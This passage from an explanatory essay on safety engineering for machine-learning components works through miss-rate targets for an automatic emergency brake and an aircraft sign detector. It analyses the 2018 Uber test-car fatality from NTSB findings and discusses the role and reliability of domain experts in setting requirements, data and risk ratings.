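The brake works alongside a driver, who is a much better safeguard. At 0.1 encounters an hour, the fleet has 2.5 million a year, and drivers fail to stop in time in 1,000 of them, or 1 in 2,500. The same tolerable rate now permits 10⁻⁷ / (0.1 × 1/2,500), or 1 sustained miss in 400. At that rate, misses would lead to 2.5 collisions a year instead of 10. The present component misses 1 in 100, so its miss rate is four times too high for a car with a driver and a thousand times too high for a car without one. A target of 1 in 1,000 would have been enough for the brake, with some margin.

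False alarms need their own target. One needless stop in 50 ends in a rear-end collision, so a tolerable rate of one collision every 10 million hours allows one needless stop every 200,000 hours. The brake makes one every 100,000 hours, which is twice that rate. Because the brake exceeds both limits, moving the threshold cannot solve the problem, and the maker needs a better component or another sensor.

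The chances can be multiplied only if each one takes account of what has already gone wrong. Drivers and cameras both have trouble seeing dark coats at night, so a driver is more likely to fail when the component does. The developers therefore have to measure the miss rate in situations that drivers also handle badly, because a test on all encounters would include many easy ones and give a rate that is too low. The other two factors are also estimates, and errors in them multiply. If the self-driving car meets twice as many pedestrians as expected and its safeguards fail twice as often, the permitted miss rate falls from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 400,000.

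### Why the error rate per image misleads

The target applies to whole encounters, and developers can convert an error rate per image into a rate per encounter only if they know how much the misses tend to occur together. Suppose the component misses a pedestrian in 1% of images, and the car can still stop if the component detects her in at least one of five. The chance of missing her in all five is 1 in 10 billion if the misses are independent and 1 in 100 if they always coincide. The self-driving car's target is 1 in 100,000, so a component with this error rate could be anywhere from 100,000 times better than required to 1,000 times worse.

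Real misses tend to cluster in difficult encounters, and a few of these can determine the chance of a sustained miss. Suppose that in 1 encounter in 200 the pedestrian wears dark clothes on a dark street, and the component misses her in 90% of images. In all other encounters it misses 0.55% of images. The average miss rate is still 1%, but the chance of a sustained miss is now about 1/200 × 0.9⁵, or 1 in 340, nearly all of it from the dark-clothed pedestrians. Using ten images instead of five lowers the chance only to about 1 in 570. A faster camera would help even less, because images taken a few milliseconds apart are almost identical.

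Developers can avoid the conversion by recording whole encounters and counting sustained misses directly. This takes far more test data, because an encounter that may supply dozens of images counts as only one sample.

### An aircraft warning system worked through

Aviation regulators set numerical limits on how often dangerous failures may occur. Engineers have so far applied these limits only to hardware and have relied on rigorous development for software, as the car industry does. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) uses such a limit to derive the performance a neural network must achieve.

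The network is part of an emergency braking system for aircraft on the ground. A forward-facing camera looks for the "No Entry" signs that mark restricted areas of an airport, and the system warns the crew if the aircraft approaches one. Pai leaves out the automatic braking and treats the pilots as the main safeguard, so a faulty warning counts as a minor failure, which regulators allow once in 1,000 flight hours. An earlier analysis used a fault tree to divide this allowance among the system's parts, and the learned component's share was 4 missed signs in 10,000 flights. An aircraft encounters two signs per flight on average, so the limit became 1 missed sign in 5,000.

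The next step is to calculate how many images the system can use to detect a sign. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 m/s, and the system can detect a sign from 85 metres. The pilot needs 3 seconds to react, during which the aircraft travels 46 metres, and braking at 6 m/s² takes another 20. That leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds. If the system processes about ten images a second, this is enough time for the 12 images that the design assumes.

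Hand-written code then confirms a sign if the network has detected it in at least 6 of the 12 images. The system therefore fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more. If each image has the same chance p of a miss and the misses are independent, the chance of failure is

P(failure) = Σ C(12, m) × pᵐ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵐ, summed from m = 7 to m = 12

where C(12, m) is the number of ways to choose m images out of 12. The result reaches the limit of 1 in 5,000 when p is about 12.4%. Pai requires a miss rate of at most 10%, which by the same formula gives about 1 failure in 20,000. A network that misses a tenth of its images would thus be good enough for a warning that may fail once in 5,000 signs.

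The permitted miss rate depends heavily on the confirmation rule. The following figures come from the same formula. The last column adds the assumption, which Pai does not make, that the network wrongly detects a sign in 10% of images without one.

| Detections needed out of 12 | Permitted misses per image | False confirmations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 1 in 230 |
| 6 | 12% | 1 in 1,850 |
| 7 | 8% | 1 in 20,000 |

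A more lenient rule allows a weaker network but confirms many more signs that do not exist. Pai's derivation leaves out false alarms, which Pai acknowledges makes the requirements too optimistic. The derivation also assumes that the camera works, that no data are lost or corrupted on the way to the warning system, and that nothing else in view looks like a "No Entry" sign.

Pai also calculates how many test images the developers need. A statistical bound called Hoeffding's inequality states that n independent samples are enough to estimate an error rate to within ε, with a chance of at most δ of being further off, if

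n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The gap between the required 10% and the limit of 12.4% is 2.4 percentage points. Pai takes half of it as a safety margin, so ε is 0.012, and sets δ at 1 in 1,000. These values require 26,393 images. The images must be independent and representative of real use, so twelve images from one approach to one sign do not count as twelve samples.

The most serious difficulty is again the assumption that misses are independent. Pai concedes that successive images of a sign are related, but argues that the assumption is acceptable for setting requirements as long as nobody relies on it to check them. The developers must therefore test the component on real sequences, against the limits for both whole signs and images.

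This defence holds only because of the test on whole signs. A network could miss 10% of images by missing every image of one sign in ten. It would then meet the image requirement but miss signs at 500 times the allowed rate. The test on 26,393 images could not detect this, because it measures only the average miss rate per image. The image requirement is useful as a design target, since a network that fails it is unlikely to be good enough. But the safety of the warning depends on how many signs the network misses, and confirming a rate of 1 in 5,000 takes a much larger test.

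### Requirements on the data

Developers have to achieve a low miss rate through the training examples because they cannot write it directly into a network's parameters. The safety requirements therefore lead to requirements on the data.

The data must first cover the operational design domain. For the brake, this means combinations of light, weather, clothing, age and position, many of which are rare in randomly collected data. Suppose children step out between parked cars in 1 encounter in 200. If a fifth of these encounters happen after dark and a tenth of those in rain, only 1 encounter in 10,000 combines all three conditions, so a random collection of 20,000 would contain about two. Pai adds that a description of the domain should include abnormal and extreme inputs as well as ordinary ones. If a network fails on such inputs, Pai regards the description as inadequate, just as aviation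 engineers treat a lack of robustness in ordinary software as a gap in its requirements.

Rare conditions are also a problem in training, because learning methods reduce the average error by allowing more errors in uncommon cases, as the National Academies point out. Developers can collect or stage more of the dangerous cases. Jacobs describes two other proposals. One is to penalise each error in training according to the harm it could cause, and the other is to minimise the largest error instead of the average.

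Adding dangerous cases makes the collection unrepresentative. If half the test encounters involve children between parked cars, the overall miss rate is a poor estimate of the miss rate on the road. Developers therefore have to calculate a miss rate for each scenario and weight it by how often the scenario occurs on the road.

Separate miss rates also allow separate targets. The tolerable rate for the self-driving car, 1 collision in 10 million hours, could be divided among three scenarios as follows:

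| Scenario | Encounters per hour | Chance that nothing else prevents harm | Share of the tolerable rate | Permitted sustained misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the open by day | 0.08 | 1 in 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 200,000 |
| Pedestrian at night under street lighting | 0.02 | 1 in 4 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Child between parked cars | 0.0005 | 3 in 5 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 10,000 |

A single overall limit would give less protection than the three separate limits, which together allow 6.5 sustained misses in 10 million hours. The car could meet that overall limit even if every miss involved a child between parked cars. It would then cause collisions at nearly four times the tolerable rate, because little else protects those children.

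The division in the table keeps the total number of collisions within the limit, but it allows more misses in the rare scenario. A child who steps out between parked cars would face about 240 times the risk per encounter that an adult faces when crossing in the open by day. A maker who finds this unacceptable can set a maximum risk for every group, but the component would then have to meet a much harder target in the scenario where it performs worst.

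The labels have to be accurate too. For object recognition, a person draws a box around each object in a training image and names it. The National Academies warn that missing boxes, misplaced boxes and wrong names can all damage performance. For the brake, a box half a metre too far to the left could put a pedestrian outside the car's path.

Wrong labels also limit what a test can establish. If the people labelling the test images overlook 1 pedestrian in 1,000, the test cannot confirm a miss rate of 1 in 100,000. When the component overlooks a pedestrian whom the labellers also overlooked, the test records a correct answer, and people and cameras tend to overlook the same pedestrians, such as those in dark coats. Developers can reduce the problem by having labellers work backwards from later images, in which the pedestrian is closer and easier to see, or by comparing the labels with lidar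 data.

Finally, the list of categories is a requirement too. If it contains "pedestrian" and "bicycle", someone has to decide how to label a woman pushing a bicycle.

### How the Uber test car's errors led to a death

The car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 had to make that decision in traffic. Its software assigned each object a class and used the class to guess where the object was going. It expected vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane to follow the lane, and it treated unknown objects as stationary. It also used the object's earlier positions to predict a path, but it discarded them every time the class changed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the sequence:

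| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
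| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system tracked the woman until the crash, so it would have passed a test that only checked whether it had detected an object. Its predictions were wrong for more than four seconds, and additional images did not correct them, because each time the software changed her class it started again without her earlier positions. The software needed to predict whether something was about to enter the car's lane. Her movement across the road was enough to predict this whatever her class, but the software made the prediction depend on how it classified her.

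Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because the design made no provision for jaywalkers. To predict such a crossing, the software could use only the pedestrian's observed speed, and only while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

When the software detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second. During this time the software was meant to check the hazard or the operator to take over, but she received no alert when the second began. Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay because false alarms might cause extreme manoeuvres. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s³. At that rate, reaching the permitted maximum of 7 m/s² takes 1.4 seconds, longer than the time that remained. By a rough calculation, hard braking with no delay and a faster build-up would have reduced the impact speed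 from 39 mph to around 20 mph.

Uber had some reason to worry about needless braking. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars in automated mode, another vehicle had rear-ended the test car, although the NTSB does not attribute these collisions to false alarms. But suppressing braking to avoid false alarms is defensible only if something else handles real emergencies, and Uber had weakened both available safeguards.

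One was the emergency brake that Volvo had built into the car. Uber's system switched it off in automated mode because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, the brake avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation came from the brake's manufacturer and assumed perfect sensors, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also found that the brake either prevented a collision with a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed the car considerably.

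The operator was the other safeguard. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one, according to Fortune. On the trip that ended in the crash, the operator looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works.

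Complacency can also make the hazard-rate formula underestimate risk. Assuming that the operator would fail 1 time in 10 would have been too optimistic for someone who looked away a third of the time. The error may grow as the system improves, since people have less reason to watch a car that rarely makes mistakes. Engineers who reduce the miss rate therefore cannot assume that the chance of nothing else preventing harm will stay the same.

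After the crash, Uber changed the requirements at several of these points, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. The software now keeps an object's earlier positions when its class changes, no longer suppresses braking, and brakes hard even when braking can only make a collision less severe. Uber raised the limit on the build-up of braking to 20 m/s³ and moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's automatic emergency braking could stay enabled. Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through the new software, which classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing only at speeds up to 25 mph, where there is more time to decide and a needless stop does less harm.

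Uber already had the information it needed to write the missing requirement. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they occasionally met pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's training had prepared them for this. But the testing unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan, and it never turned what the operators knew about pedestrians into a requirement on the software.

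## What domain experts contribute

Knowledge like that of Uber's test operators makes a machine safer only if it changes the requirements, the data or the tests.

### Experts, engineers, operators and annotators

A domain expert has working knowledge of the physical process or its use. For the brake, the expert could be a driving instructor who has watched hundreds of learners overlook pedestrians. A safety engineer can run a hazard analysis and knows what the standards require, but may never have taught anyone to drive. A data scientist prepares the data and trains the component. An operator, in this case the driver, runs or supervises the machine in daily use. An annotator labels the training images, usually by following written instructions.

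One person can fill several of these roles. An operator with twenty years' experience is usually also a domain expert, while a new one is not. Most annotators can draw a box around a pedestrian without special knowledge, but finding a hairline fracture in an X-ray takes medical training.

Azamnouri, Haug and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a semiconductor company for *Exploring Collaboration and Communication Challenges in ML Engineering Teams* and identified 16 collaboration problems, of which participants mentioned unclear roles and duties most often. Physicists at the company also trained models, and data scientists often ran the whole process from data extraction to the finished model because their teams had no specialists. In such a team, the person training the model may end up deciding what counts as a defect.

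### Five kinds of competence

Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, divides the competence needed for safety work into five kinds:

- Domain knowledge is an understanding of how the system works physically and how failures spread through it.
- Standards expertise covers the applicable standards and the approval process.
- Operational experience comes from debugging real systems and investigating incidents, and concerns how systems fail in practice.
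- Contextual understanding means recognising that the same failure can be more or less severe depending on the place, the users and the available safeguards.
- Judgement is the ability to estimate severity and likelihood, which people develop by comparing their predictions with what happened.

Few people are strong in all five areas. In Siddique's example team, a certified safety engineer contributes standards expertise and judgement, a field expert contributes domain knowledge and context, and a test engineer contributes operational experience and context. Some engineers become strong in most areas after years of both domain and safety work, but a company cannot plan its processes around finding one.

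In Siddique's example, a humanoid robot's arm moves unexpectedly, and the severity depends on where the robot is used. It is low in a supervised factory cell and high in a rehabilitation clinic, where patients have limited mobility. It is critical in the home of an elderly person with dementia, who may not recognise or respond to a warning signal.

The arm moves with the same speed and force in all three places, so a robotics engineer's knowledge cannot explain the difference in risk. A standards specialist would notice that industrial robots and personal care robots have separate standards, and a test engineer might know what triggers the movement. But the team also needs a nurse or carer to explain that the person at home may ignore the warning tone. Much of the difference lies in what ISO 26262 calls controllability, because the factory worker can step back and the patient may not be able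 to.

The example also shows that the five kinds overlap. A nurse's knowledge of how people with dementia react to alarms could count as domain knowledge, operational experience or context. Siddique accepts that the kinds are correlated in practice, and the team profiles are illustrations rather than measurements. The scheme is more useful as a checklist for assembling a team than as a way to score its members.

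### Conditions, hazards and labels

Experts can help define the operating conditions from the start of a project. In *Collaborative AI Needs Stronger Assurances Driven by Risks*, Adigun, Camilli and colleagues (2021) simulated a robot arm that works beside a person at a conveyor belt. A neural network detects the person's hands in a camera image so that the arm can keep a safe distance. The developers describe the surroundings with quantities such as lighting and belt speed, and they need domain knowledge to choose realistic ranges, for example 100 to 10,000 lux for the lighting. In one simulation, raising the belt speed from 0.1 to 0.5 m/s made the arm violate the safe distance. Developers would have missed this hazard if they had assumed that the belt never exceeds 0.2 m/s, an assumption that a production engineer could check because they know how fast the line runs when orders are late.

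Experts also suggest possible hazards and their causes. A driving instructor has seen many drivers rest a foot lightly on the brake pedal, a habit that could stop the automatic brake from acting. In factories, the cause of a hazard may lie in a different discipline from its effect. *Multi-view-Model Risk Assessment in Cyber-Physical Production Systems Engineering* (Biffl, Lüder and colleagues, 2021) describes a machine that screws engines to car bodies, where a loose joint can crack the body and weaken the car. A mechanical engineer might look for a worn part when the cause is a wrong setting in the motor's control software, so finding it takes someone who knows how the mechanical parts and the software are connected.

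Domain experts decide what each label means. In *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), data scientists in health care and education described refining label definitions with clinicians and educators. *Development and Validation of ML-DQA* (2022) points out that clinical expertise is also necessary to judge whether health data are complete and plausible. For example, a simple range check would treat a resting heart rate of 45 the same way in a trained cyclist, for whom it is normal, and in a newborn, for whom it is an emergency.

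Experts often disagree about labels. Suppose two driving instructors watch the same 1,000 video clips and mark those in which a pedestrian is about to step into the road. Each marks 50 clips, but only 30 are the same. They agree on 96% of all clips, since both left 930 unmarked. This sounds good until one considers that two people who each marked 5% of the clips at random would agree on 90.5%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

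kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The instructors agree on fewer than half of the 70 clips that at least one of them marked.

The two instructors can review the 40 disputed clips to find out why they disagreed. One may have marked everyone standing at the kerb with a phone, and the other only people who were already leaning forward. Once they notice this, they can agree on a written rule for the annotators. If a third instructor cast the deciding vote instead, each clip would get a label, but the annotators would still have no written rule to follow.

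Developers sometimes try to find bad labels automatically. For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners, nine of them in automotive and safety-critical AI. One engineer explained that a script cannot detect a misplaced lane marking in lidar data, and that people cannot check every marking. The engineer's team trains a model on the existing labels, runs it on all the data and rechecks the sequences where its output differs most from the labels. This finds many mistakes, but a model trained on faulty labels can reproduce their faults, so experts also need to check some of the labels that match its output.

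### Scenarios, responses and failures in use

During testing, experts can judge whether the scenarios are realistic. Software can generate many inputs that make a component fail, but Adigun and colleagues note that many of these are unrealistic because the methods ignore the setting where the machine works. For example, a generated pedestrian might accelerate from standing to 8 m/s in half a second, which no human can do. Engineers would waste time making the brake handle this case. But experts can also reject a scenario only because they have never seen it, so violating a physical limit is a better reason to delete a scenario than being unfamiliar.

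Experts also have to specify the correct response. This matters most when a network learns to drive by imitating recordings of human drivers, because the recorded behaviour serves as the label. Gopinath and colleagues report that teams have to judge whether the driving was good enough to learn from. For example, a data scientist might keep a recording of a driver rolling slowly through a stop sign because it is smooth and has no sensor errors, but a driving instructor would remove it.

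Domain experts also have the task of spotting shortcuts, such as a model's use of snow to recognise bears. One interviewee described how a driving model may learn to associate a red light with moving forward. In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021), a developer describes how a drop of oil or water can blur part of a medical image, and how a model may mistake the blur for cancer. A pathologist who sees which part of the image led to the diagnosis can recognise the droplet.

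After release, experts help interpret incidents. Developers of a system that detects traffic violations in India told Sambasivan and colleagues that weather could move the cameras, and that even a slight movement could make detection fail. A data scientist who saw only the error rate might conclude that traffic had changed and retrain the model, whereas a technician who maintains the cameras would first check the mounting.

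### A field test of what experts believe

Most of these examples show that experts can catch errors, but not how often their beliefs are right or how much they improve a model. In *Tiny Machine-Learning Operations within Cyber-Physical Systems*, Scaramuzza and Tamburri (2026) tested both on a machine that buries power cables for offshore wind farms.

The machine is a remotely operated trencher that drives along the seabed. Its water jets loosen the soil, and a guide at the back pushes the cable down to the required depth. If the force on the cable exceeds a safety limit, the guide retracts to protect the cable. The cable may then lie too shallow, and the crew has to make a costly second pass. Operators therefore want a warning before the load on the guide peaks. Their live dashboard makes no predictions, and its data can arrive up to 15 minutes late.

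Scaramuzza and Tamburri asked four domain experts what causes the peaks and collected seven beliefs. They turned each testable belief into a feature, a number calculated from the sensor data. A configuration file specified each feature's sensor, calculation and time window, so specialists could change the window without programming. For the belief that steady loads stay steady, the feature was the variance of the guide's load between 100 and 70 seconds earlier. For the belief that speeding up causes peaks, one feature was the average change in speed over the last three seconds, and another covered an earlier period.

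The time windows were based partly on physics. The front tools work about 15 metres ahead of the guide. At a typical speed of 250 metres an hour, the guide reaches the same soil about 3.6 minutes later, so the front tools can give early warning of what the guide will meet.

The features went into a logistic regression, a simple model that calculates the chance of a peak as

P(peak) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ))

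where each x is a feature and each β is a coefficient fitted to the data. A positive coefficient means that the chance of a peak rises with the feature. Scaramuzza and Tamburri counted a belief as confirmed only if its coefficient had the expected sign consistently across cables. The first project had 42 cables in mostly sandy soil, and the second had 11 in harder, more varied soil.

| Belief about the load on the guide | First project | Second project |
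|---|---|---|
| Pushing the cable deeper raises it | Confirmed | Confirmed, with a stronger effect |
| It stays steady when instrument loads are steady | Confirmed, but less stable | Confirmed, and more consistent |
| Speeding up raises it | Not supported | No result reported |
| Dense or cohesive soil raises it | Inconsistent | Raises it where boulders are also likely |
| Boulders raise it suddenly | Not testable | No consistent effect on their own |
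| Steering makes the guide scrape the trench wall | Not testable | No result reported |
| Raising the jetting tools leaves a shallower trench | Not testable | No result reported |

Three beliefs could not be tested on the first project because the sand was uniform and free of boulders, and crews had no reason to steer around hazards or raise the tools.

Scaramuzza and Tamburri tested how well the model predicts peaks on each new cable after training it on the cables already buried. It reached an AUC of 0.84, which means that it gives a random moment with a peak a higher score than a random moment without one 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its warnings came up to three minutes before a peak. The model with the confirmed beliefs produced about half as many false alarms as the same kind of model using raw sensor data, while detecting the same share of peaks.

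They also replayed the model's speed recommendations against the recorded projects and estimated that following them would have cut non-productive time by 11%. The model needs only 32 kB of memory, so it can run on a small chip in the trencher without waiting for the dashboard.

### How far the trenching results go

The halving of false alarms is the study's best evidence that expert knowledge improves a model, but it is hard to interpret without absolute numbers. A crew could probably tolerate 10 false alarms per shift, down from 20 with the raw-data model, but might start ignoring warnings if the drop were from 200 to 100. The study does not report either model's false-alarm rate, and it describes the raw-data model's AUC only as "lower".

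The comparison also does not isolate the experts' contribution. The better model used only beliefs that had passed the test, so its advantage comes from expert knowledge and data analysis together. A model that included every testable belief might have done worse. Scaramuzza and Tamburri also chose the features by examining their effects on the first project's cables, so a score on those cables may be too favourable. They report no separate AUC for the second project, although the two confirmed effects held there.

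The 11% saving is even less certain, because no crew followed the recommendations. If a trencher slows down, it reaches every later stretch of seabed at a different time and with a different load, so the recording cannot show what would have happened. Scaramuzza and Tamburri call the figure indicative and propose a live trial.

The finding on speed matters most for safety. The experts expected speeding up to cause peaks, and the data showed no consistent effect. But crews tend to accelerate only when conditions are good, and may adjust the jets beforehand. Suppose the chance of a peak in easy soil is 2% at normal speed and 4% when accelerating, while in hard soil it is 4% and 8%. If crews speed up in easy soil and keep their speed in hard soil, the logs will show peaks 4% of the time at both speeds, even though speeding up doubles the risk in either soil.

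Scaramuzza and Tamburri recognise that the crews' caution may hide a real effect of speed, and they keep speed as a candidate for further tests. They also describe the belief as refuted, but "not supported" is safer. If the effect is real, a system that advises crews to go faster could cause the peaks it was meant to prevent, because it may not detect the signs that make an experienced operator hold back.

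The second project produced an error in the opposite direction. Scaramuzza and Tamburri examined the cable directly and found that a layer of very dense sand had only seemed to greatly reduce the chance of peaks. The shares of the soil layers always add up to one, so a change in one share changes the others, and the trenching had gone through different phases. They could find the mistake because the model had a visible coefficient for each layer. In a large neural network, the same false rule could have gone unnoticed and reached the operators as advice.

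Several choices in the study could also have affected its results. The industry has no standard definition of a harmful peak, so Scaramuzza and Tamburri defined one as a load well above its recent average and set the threshold by trial and error. They judged the beliefs by the sign and stability of the coefficients, without formal statistical tests. All the data come from one company and one trencher.

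### What happens when experts come late

The trenching team asked the experts before building the model, but many teams do not. Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States and Africa who worked on applications such as health care, road safety and wildlife conservation. They found that 92% of the practitioners had experienced at least one data cascade, a chain of harmful effects that starts with a problem in the data. Inadequate domain expertise had triggered a cascade for 23 of them (43.4%). Developers usually approached experts only when a model was failing, and otherwise involved them mainly in collecting data.

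In one project, developers deployed a model to predict where poachers would strike, but patrollers then said the predicted locations were wrong. The developers worked with them and learned that most poaching attacks were missing from the data. The model's predictions could have led a small number of patrollers to the wrong places, leaving other areas open to poachers. The patrollers could have pointed out the gap in the data before anyone trained the model.

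Consulting experts late is expensive because teams may have to collect and label the data again. Teams may be able to afford to collect some data only once, such as data from a road safety survey or an underwater expedition. However, the percentages come from developers describing their own projects, and the study did not compare projects that involved experts early with those that involved them late. It gives good reasons to consult experts early but cannot show how many failures this would prevent.

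A process engineer in the study by Azamnouri and colleagues described a project in which integration was estimated to take 100 hours. It took about two after the departments talked directly about what each needed and could deliver. This is one person's account of one project, but seven of the 12 participants named fragmented communication in the early stages as a problem.

Experts can also misjudge a model because they don't know how it works. At the same company, a model marked more defective areas than human inspectors did, and some colleagues concluded that it was worse. The additional areas may have been false alarms, or defects that the inspectors had overlooked. Comparing the model with the inspectors cannot settle this, since the inspectors may be wrong. The team would need a more reliable check, such as cutting up some of the parts.

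Newer studies suggest that involving experts early is not enough if nobody is responsible for the whole path from data to behaviour. The practitioners interviewed by Gopinath and colleagues described teams that were each responsible for a data source, a model or a check. A defect could pass through several stages that all looked correct before anyone noticed it. The path also often involves more than one company. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) classifies labelling errors in the supply chain for automated driving, based on interviews with 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes. Practitioners found the classification useful for tracing errors to their causes and improving the instructions to annotators.

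Biffl and colleagues propose a clearer division of work for factories. Senior experts had told them about machine-learning projects that found invalid correlations in engineering data and led to ineffective changes. In their method, a domain expert and a quality manager first write down how a cause could lead to a failure, such as a wrong motor setting leading to a loose screw. A data analyst then tests this hypothesis, and the expert and the manager interpret the result. Experts in car manufacturing found the method useful in a trial, but the trial covered only one screwing machine, and some of the method's developers had carried it out.

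### Costs and objections

Expert time is scarce. If an expert needs three minutes to label one encounter with a pedestrian, 20,000 encounters take 1,000 hours, or 2,000 if two experts label each one. The maker could instead have pairs of trained annotators label every encounter and send an expert only those they disagree on. If the pairs disagree on 4%, the expert labels 800 encounters, which takes 40 hours. Annotators can also agree on a wrong label, so the expert should check a random sample of the rest. A sample of 1,000 would add 50 hours.

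Project teams often hide the cost of data collection by giving the work to people who already have a full-time job. Sambasivan and colleagues describe nurses, patrollers and farmers who had to collect data without adequate pay for it. This can also reduce the quality of the data. In one conservation project, field workers often forgot to change a setting on a GPS app, so it recorded their position every hour instead of every five minutes, which made the data useless for the model.

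Much of what experts know is tacit, which means they use it but cannot fully state it. The seven beliefs about the trencher did not include the fact that crews speed up mainly when conditions are good, although this may explain the most surprising result. An interview about the causes of peaks is unlikely to reveal such a habit. Developers are more likely to discover it by watching operators at work, or by replaying a recording and asking at each point what the operator would do next and why. Poor documentation adds to the problem. At the semiconductor company, a shared database stored types of measurement as numbers with no explanation of what they meant, so finding the right data took time and domain expertise.

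A model may not learn everything the experts know, even with a lot of data. The trenching study offers some evidence of this, because the model without expert knowledge used the same sensors and raised about twice as many false alarms. But both models were simple, and a larger one might have learned the time delays without help. More data of the same kind would not have solved the problem with speed, because the crews' caution would have shaped those data too. To find out what happens when a trencher accelerates in hard soil, someone has to try it or understand the physics. Collecting more records from the same source would not have supplied the missing poaching attacks either.

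Experts can also be wrong. Developers can reduce this danger by testing experts' beliefs about causes against data, as the trenching team did. *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (2025) proposes a peer-approval process for changes to training data, involving people with different backgrounds.

Finally, a company can consult experts without changing anything. It may invite a driving instructor to a workshop, file the minutes and list the workshop as evidence of safety. Reviewers can detect this if developers record what they did with each of the instructor's statements. "Children often run out after a ball" could lead to a requirement to slow down when a ball crosses the road, a set of staged test encounters or a request for more training data. The developers may also reject the statement, but must write down why. The trenching team's configuration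 file similarly tied each testable belief to a feature and a result that others could check.

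## How far expert judgements of risk can be trusted

Safety engineers ask experts for ratings and numbers as well as facts. Someone has to judge how badly a needless stop could injure people, how often vehicles follow closely and how many drivers would react in time. Changing any of these judgements by one step changes the brake's integrity level. Developers can check that children run after balls by watching a street, but an instructor's estimate that 1 driver in 10 would fail to cancel a needless stop is much harder to check.

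### Agreement, accuracy and calibration

A judgement is reliable if different experts give the same answer to the same question, or if one expert gives the same answer when asked again. It is accurate if it is close to the truth. An expert is well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right.

*Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) illustrates accuracy and calibration with a jar of marbles. If the jar holds 250 marbles, a guess of 240 is more accurate than one of 230. People who give ranges and claim to be 90% sure of each are well calibrated if 90% of the ranges contain the true number, and overconfident if fewer do. A narrow range is more useful than a wide one, but only if the person giving it is well calibrated.

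Experts can agree and still be wrong. Suppose 30 in 100 drivers would fail to cancel a needless stop. Three instructors who trained at the same school estimate 9, 10 and 11, all about a third of the true figure. Three experts with different backgrounds estimate 5, 30 and 80. Two estimates that are 75 apart cannot both be within 37 of the truth, so at least one of these experts must be badly wrong, even if nobody knows the true figure. For this reason, Rae and Alexander call reliability a prerequisite for accuracy. The rule applies to individual experts, because errors can cancel out in an average. The second panel's average of 38 is closer to the truth than the first panel's 10.

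### The argument for letting experts set the ratings

The usual case for relying on domain experts has four premises:

1. A risk rating depends on how severe the harm is, how often the situation arises and whether people can avoid the harm.
2. These are facts about a process and the people who use it.
3. Domain experts know more of these facts than other people do.
4. People who know more about a process are better at estimating how often it goes wrong.
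5. So the ratings of domain experts should count for more than those of other people.

The fourth premise is the weak one. Rae and Alexander consider three advantages that experts might have in estimating the risk of major accidents: private information, an understanding of causes, and general skill at forecasting.

An expert's private information helps only if the expert has seen enough similar events, and major accidents are too rare for that. Even with plenty of data, the advantage can be small. In one experiment that Rae and Alexander describe, insurance underwriters judged death rates of the kind they worked with every day and did only slightly better than lay people. The advantage disappears when experts predict something nobody knows yet. They then tend to give narrower ranges than lay people without being more accurate.

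Experience improves experts' estimates only if they learn how accurate those estimates were. Rae and Alexander cite an argument that the failure rates required of safety-critical systems are too low to demonstrate, so the people who estimate them never get feedback. This is less true of mass-produced machines. The cars fitted with the brake drive a total of 25 million hours a year, so a failure that happens once in a million hours would happen 25 times a year. The maker could compare the number of failures with the experts' estimates, but only after the cars are on the road.

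Rae and Alexander think the most plausible advantage experts have is that they understand causes. Experts can model fires, loaded structures and tomorrow's weather because they know the physical laws involved. The advantage is greatest when a few laws from a single field determine the outcome. For example, an engineer can calculate that a car braking at 8 m/s² from 60 km/h stops in about 17 metres. But the number of pedestrians who step out in front of it depends on schools, weather, parking and phones, and no one profession understands all of these. The forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong doubts even the narrower claim that experts have this advantage within a single field, and holds that accuracy stops improving after a small amount of domain knowledge.

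Some people seem to be good at forecasting in general. A large forecasting competition identified "superforecasters", who did unusually well on questions about world events. But Rae and Alexander point out that these people may simply have known more about politics. A company could identify similar people only from their past forecasts, and rare accidents provide too few of these.

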